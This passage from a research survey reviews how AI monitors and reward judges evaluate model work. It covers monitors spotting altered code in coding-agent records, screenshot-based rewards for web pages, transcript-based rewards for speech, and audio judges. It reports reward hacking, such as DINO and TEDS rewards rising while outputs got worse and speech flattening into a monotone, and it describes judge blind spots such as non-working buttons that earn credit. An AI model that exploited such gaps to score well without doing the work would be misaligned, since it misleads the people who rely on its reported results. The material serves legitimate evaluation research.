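Sun and colleagues tested the method with eight monitor models. In one test, they altered five behaviours in each of 100 software projects so that the code contradicted its documentation but still passed the existing tests. The monitor had to find the altered code. In another, they cut off 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, each just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that prompted the objection and cite evidence for it. The table gives averages over the eight models.

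| Measure | Original record or code | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locating altered code (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Identifying the decision the user objected to (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Sessions with at least one correct piece of evidence cited | 51% | 56% |

The improvement was largest for finding code. Gains on the user sessions were small, but all eight models cited correct evidence more often. The models improved less consistently at identifying the decision, and one did slightly worse. Two language models scored that measure, while fixed rules scored the other two measures.

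Longer records made the task harder. For three of the monitors, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the share for the longest third to 53%.

Building the groups requires no model calls, but the monitor still has to read them. In the software tests, the monitor had up to eight rounds to search and read, and each read returned up to about 65,000 tokens.

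The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed, but the record contained only a stored response from an earlier request, so there was no evidence that the service was working. In another, validation data had leaked into the training set and made a result look better than it was. Codex reported the main problem in none of the five tasks on its own, but in all five with the added reviews. Since every task contained a known problem, these cases can't show how often the reviews would interrupt people unnecessarily.

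## Code judged as pictures and speech judged as transcripts

A judge can see a model's work in a different form from the one the model produced. A browser turns a web page's code into a picture, and a speech recogniser turns a recording into text. A screenshot makes it obvious that two buttons overlap, which a judge reading the code may not notice. But a judge who reads only the transcript of "that's fine" can't tell whether the speaker was pleased or furious.

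The code, with its images and fonts, determines what the browser draws, so the picture adds no information. The browser only calculates the layout, which the judge would otherwise have to work out. A transcript, however, loses information, because many different recordings have the same transcript.

### One score for thousands of tokens

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, trained language models to write web pages using scores for pictures of the pages. The training loop has five steps:

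1. The policy receives a request and writes a plan and the page's code.
2. An isolated browser runs the code and takes three screenshots, one after the page loads and the others one and two seconds later, to capture animations.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, receives the request, the code and the screenshots, and gives the page one score. If any screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero.
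4. The policy can ask the same model for written feedback and revise the page. The system keeps a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version.
5. GRPO updates the policy, using eight attempts at each request.

The score applies to the whole picture, but training has to make individual tokens more or less likely. Every token of plan and code in an attempt gets GRPO's usual equal credit:

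credit = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation),

which ReLook limits to between −2 and 2. Suppose four attempts have an overlapping menu and a reward of 0.4, and the other four have a reward of 0.6. Every token in the first four gets a credit of −1, including the code for a perfectly good footer. If the same footer also appears in the better attempts, it gets +1 there and the effects roughly cancel. The code that causes the overlap gets only −1. This separates good code from bad only over many attempts, and until then, harmless code gets credit or blame by chance.

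The feedback is part of the same text, but the policy didn't generate it, so its tokens get no credit. A separate loss can teach the policy to imitate the feedback, so it can later revise its pages without the vision model. This cut the average time per request from 123 to 18 seconds.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Visual score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6 |
| Rewards from screenshots | 24.9 |
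| Also zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.8 |
| Also keeping only revisions that improve the score | 27.9 |
| The last version, used without the vision model | 25.4 |

The researchers had first tried to penalise revisions that lowered the score, but the policy responded by asking for feedback less often.

A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the scores in the table, but like the training judge, it worked from screenshots at three moments, so it would usually miss any fault that the training judge couldn't see. On a benchmark with unit tests, the untrained model passed 65.0% and the full method passed 67.5%. The version trained only on screenshot scores passed 63.3%, less than the untrained model. Five people also ran the code for 100 tasks. A majority preferred the fully trained model on 50 tasks and the original on 20.

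Equal credit becomes less precise as the work gets longer. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a model on development sessions with a median of 153 turns. They divide each session into segments and estimate how much of a hidden checklist the page satisfies at each boundary, using the text of the page the agent last loaded. Segments followed by progress get more credit, and segments followed by setbacks get less. The credit for segment k is A + δₖ, where A comes from the final score and the adjustments satisfy

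Σ nₖδₖ = 0,

with nₖ the number of tokens in the segment. The adjustments therefore move credit within a session without changing its total. For example, if A is 0.5 and two equally long segments have adjustments of 0.3 and −0.3, their tokens get credits of 0.8 and 0.2.

On a website benchmark, WebCoder scored 41.1 before training, 52.6 after training with equal credit, and 62.4 after training with this method. Some of the difference came from whether the site ran at all, which it did on 80% of tasks with the method and 67% without it.

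### Near-perfect scores for wrong charts

When a correct version of the page exists, comparing its code with the generated code would be simpler than asking a vision model. But Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebRenderBench* that this can penalise correct work, because different code can produce the same page. Their reward instead compares the positions and styles of elements after the browser has drawn both pages.

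The opposite error also occurs. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a picture of a chart, table or drawing into code that reproduces it. One table scored 0.92 out of 1 on TEDS, which compares the structure and contents of the code, even though its headings and some of its numbers were wrong.

Comparing pictures isn't always enough either. Researchers often use features from DINO, an image model, to measure how similar two pictures are. By this measure, one chart had a similarity above 0.99 despite errors in its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis. DINO is trained to disregard small shifts that don't change what a photograph shows, but a small shift in a chart can change the data it shows.

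Visual-ERM is a reward model that receives the original picture and the reproduction, then lists each difference with its location and severity. Liu and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures that contained deliberate errors or came from weaker models, with labels from GPT-5-mini. The reward for code that runs is

1 + (1 − S/S_max),

where S is the total severity of the differences and S_max is the highest total in the batch. If a chart's differences add up to 3 and the worst chart's add up to 10, the reward is 1.7.

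The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each kind of reward.

| Reward | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| TEDS | Not reported | 74.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

During training on charts, the text-based and DINO rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. A flat curve alone is weak evidence of this, because the reward also stops rising when a policy has learned the task. The DINO reward also produced most of the improvement on charts. The results on tables are stronger evidence of reward hacking. Training on DINO similarity lowered the average by 11.5 points, probably because a table's meaning depends on small text. Training on TEDS raised the policy's TEDS score by only 0.3 points and made the text less accurate.

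For drawings, the researchers started from another model, VinciCoder. Visual-ERM raised its overall score from 87.9 to 91.6, while DINO lowered it to 86.3. The 4.1-point gain in the paper's summary matches the gain in one component of this score, structural similarity.

The list of differences also helped without further training. Qwen3-VL-8B's chart score fell to 65.7 when it revised its charts using its own criticism, but rose to 77.6 when it used Visual-ERM's.

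### Buttons that look right

A screenshot shows a page's appearance but not what happens when someone uses it. In one of Dou's test projects, three links did nothing when clicked, and a picture of the page did not show this. In another, WebCoder built a price calculator that worked for four of the five quantities tested. For 499 postcards, it displayed "$344.30.9999999992724" instead of $344.31, an error that a judge can find only by entering 499.

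WebCoder's training judge built and opened each site, ran automatic checks, and had a vision model grade a screenshot. For sites built from a written description, the vision model's functionality grade contributed only 7% of the reward. The model based that grade on visual cues, so a button that looked right but did nothing could get full credit.

In the final test, a judge operated each finished site in a browser and checked it against a hidden checklist. After training on appearance and automatic checks, WebCoder scored 90.8 for interaction, compared with 79.8 for the model it started from. WebCoder delivered a working site on all 40 tasks and the starting model on 38, which can account for at most 5 of the 11 points. WebCoder also had tools to run and inspect its pages while it worked, which may explain part of the rest.

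Dou and colleagues also asked front-end developers to compare the two models' sites, but showed them only screenshots. The developers preferred WebCoder's site on 13 tasks and the original model's on 10, with 17 ties. In their comments, they disagreed mainly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrowed a list.

Operating the site does not reveal every fault. A page can look right and pass every check of its behaviour while exposing a secret key in its code. ReLook's judge receives the code along with the screenshots, so it could in principle notice such a key, but it scores appearance and interaction.

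### Training speech on its transcript

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) used the opposite conversion to train TWIST, a model that continues a spoken passage directly in speech. TWIST's continuations were often repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers had it generate several for each opening, transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper, and had the language model Mistral 7B rate the transcripts from 1 to 5. They then paired good continuations with bad ones.

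They trained TWIST on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]),

where σ is the logistic function, c and r are the chosen and rejected continuations, π and π₀ give their probabilities under the current and original models, and β controls how strongly training responds to differences from the original model. The log probability of a recording is the sum over its speech tokens. As with web pages, one judgment therefore affects every token, even though the judge read only words.

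| Measure | Smaller model, before | After | Larger model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rating of the content | 1.82 | 2.43 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Choosing the right ending for a spoken story | 69.7% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 86.8% |
| Predicted audio quality (MOSnet) | 3.99 | 3.94 | 3.80 | 3.99 |

The content improved considerably, while audio quality changed little. Nobody judged whether the tone of voice suited the words, and human listeners rated only how meaningful the continuations were.

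TWIST may also have had little control over its tone. Its tokens mainly encode content, and its tokeniser discards much of the timing by merging consecutive repeats. A separate program turns the tokens into sound.

Training can do more damage when the model controls intonation. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied prosody, the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech, in models that read text aloud. When the reward depended on how accurately a recogniser could transcribe the speech, the models made fewer errors but began to speak in a monotone. This reward gave no credit for lively speech, and flat speech is presumably easier to transcribe. The researchers instead trained on a few hundred human comparisons of recordings per round. On Korean call-centre dialogues, listeners preferred this version to the one trained on transcription accuracy and to strong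 commercial systems.

Another option is to limit which tokens a judgment can change. *WavAlign* (2026) does this for models that produce both text and speech tokens, because applying preferences about content to the whole output often made the speech sound worse. It applies those preferences only to the text tokens and trains the speech tokens on examples of good speech. This keeps judgments about content from degrading the sound, but doesn't teach the model which of two ways of speaking is better.

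Other systems judge the sound separately. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) scores content with a language model, audio quality with an automatic metric, and emotion by comparison with a human recording. *GSRM* (2026) uses language models to label transcripts for qualities such as spontaneity, but relies on human labels for how natural the audio sounds. *SDiaReward* (2026) trains its reward model on 11,000 pairs of spoken dialogues.

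### Judges that receive the audio

A model that accepts sound could replace the language model that reads transcripts. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, tested five such judges on 5,175 pairs of recordings. For each pair, the judges chose the recording that better matched a requested style, speed, emphasis, age or gender, or declared a tie. Six people judged a sample of 250 pairs and were right 79.2% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.5% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

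In some pairs, both speakers said the same words. In others, the words differed.

| Judge | Style, same words | Style, different words | Emphasis, same words | Emphasis, different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | 85.3% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 36.6% | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.2% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 53.4% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 83.6% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 45.2% |

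Guessing would be right a third of the time. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the words when judging style. For example, a judge asked which speaker sounds sad might pick the one whose words are sadder.

However, ties may explain much of the drop. Half of the style pairs were ties, and Gemini recognised only 18% of them. The published averages imply that ties were more common among pairs with different words. If every pair with the same words had a correct winner, Gemini's accuracy on the different-word pairs that also had a winner would be about 74% and GPT-4o Audio's about 72%, higher than with the same words. The test therefore gives clear evidence that the models choose a winner when a pair is tied, but weaker evidence that words mislead them.

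Most models did better on emphasis when the words differed. The researchers suggest that the models detect broad differences between sentences more easily than a change of stress on one word. An uneven share of ties could contribute here too.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether audio helps models notice unsafe content in conversations. They took 100 safe dialogues and made 24,000 variants, each with one turn rewritten to be unsafe at one of five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser then spoke the new turn. Judges rated safety from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured sensitivity as

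min over i of (s₀ − sᵢ),

where s₀ is the average rating of the safe dialogues and sᵢ is the average at severity i. If safe dialogues average 0.9 and the hardest level to detect averages 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.2.

Llama 3.1, which read only the transcripts, was the most sensitive judge, at 0.457. The best of the three audio models in the main test reached 0.280. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of audio alone. Adding audio to the transcript barely changed the sensitivity of Qwen2-Audio (0.229 to 0.231) or Audio Flamingo 3, while MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone. The figures depend heavily on the set-up. In a later comparison of six models, Qwen2-Audio scored −0.015 with the transcript and −0.114 with both transcript and audio.

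Llama's result required an exact transcript. With transcripts from either of two versions of Whisper, its sensitivity fell to between 0.28 and 0.29, although Whisper got only 2% to 5% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence of harm is often in just a few words, so a small error can remove it.

The benchmark favours transcripts, because every unsafe variant has different words from the original. It can't measure how often a judge would miss a threat that depends entirely on tone of voice. In a separate test, the researchers reversed short stretches of audio, which made the words unintelligible but kept the general pattern of loudness and timing. Prosody still had some effects on the ratings, but they differed between models and didn't consistently make the judges better.

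### Missing information and ignored information

A judge who reads only transcripts cannot distinguish two recordings with the same transcript. A judge who hears the recordings can, but may still rate them equally. The learner gets the same signal in both cases, and cannot learn from equal ratings to prefer one tone of voice to another.

A judge that lacks information needs another view, such as audio instead of a transcript or a working site instead of a screenshot. If the judge is ignoring information it already has, a better judge may be enough. On a benchmark of small differences between two pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 score of 5.3 out of 100, and Visual-ERM, the same model after training, scored 42.1. Visual-ERM still missed many differences or reported false ones, although the pictures contained everything it needed. Vision-language judges that accept a wrong answer because of a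 plausible explanation can also see the evidence.

To find out where audio models lose prosody, Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined four of them internally. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words, spoken as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. First, they trained simple classifiers on the output of each model's audio encoder, the part that processes sound before the language model receives it. Next, they checked whether the language model's late layers already favoured the correct word, such as "question" over "statement". Finally, they compared the model's answers in three conditions: with the transcript alone, with the audio, and with a transcript that stated the tone in words. The measure

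(audio − transcript)/(transcript with stated tone − transcript)

gives the share of the possible improvement that the audio achieved.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotions, CREMA-D | Emotions, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded | 59% |

(CREMA-D and VESUS are collections of emotional speech. DeSTA2.5 had trained on CREMA-D.)

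In seven of the eleven cases, the late layers distinguished the categories, but the models used this information only partly or not at all in their answers. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" every time. Phi-4 had a different problem with emotions, because its audio encoder didn't preserve enough information about them for the language model to use. Audio Flamingo 3 used nearly all the available information on CREMA-D, which shows that models can use prosody.

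The evidence is weaker for telling questions from statements. Except in DeSTA2.5, the models' late layers contained only 0.2 to 0.4 bits of usable information about this distinction, out of a possible 1 bit. Some of their errors may therefore come from a weak internal signal.

Peng and Nuchged also changed the internal states directly. For each distinction, they calculated the average difference between the two categories in one layer and added a multiple of it while the model processed a recording. This raised the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised from 37% to 100%, so the internal signal can influence the answer. But the same change pushes every recording towards "angry", and in these tests a strong enough push also made models misjudge some recordings from the other category. A judge adjusted this way would give more credit for anger without necessarily becoming better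 at detecting it.
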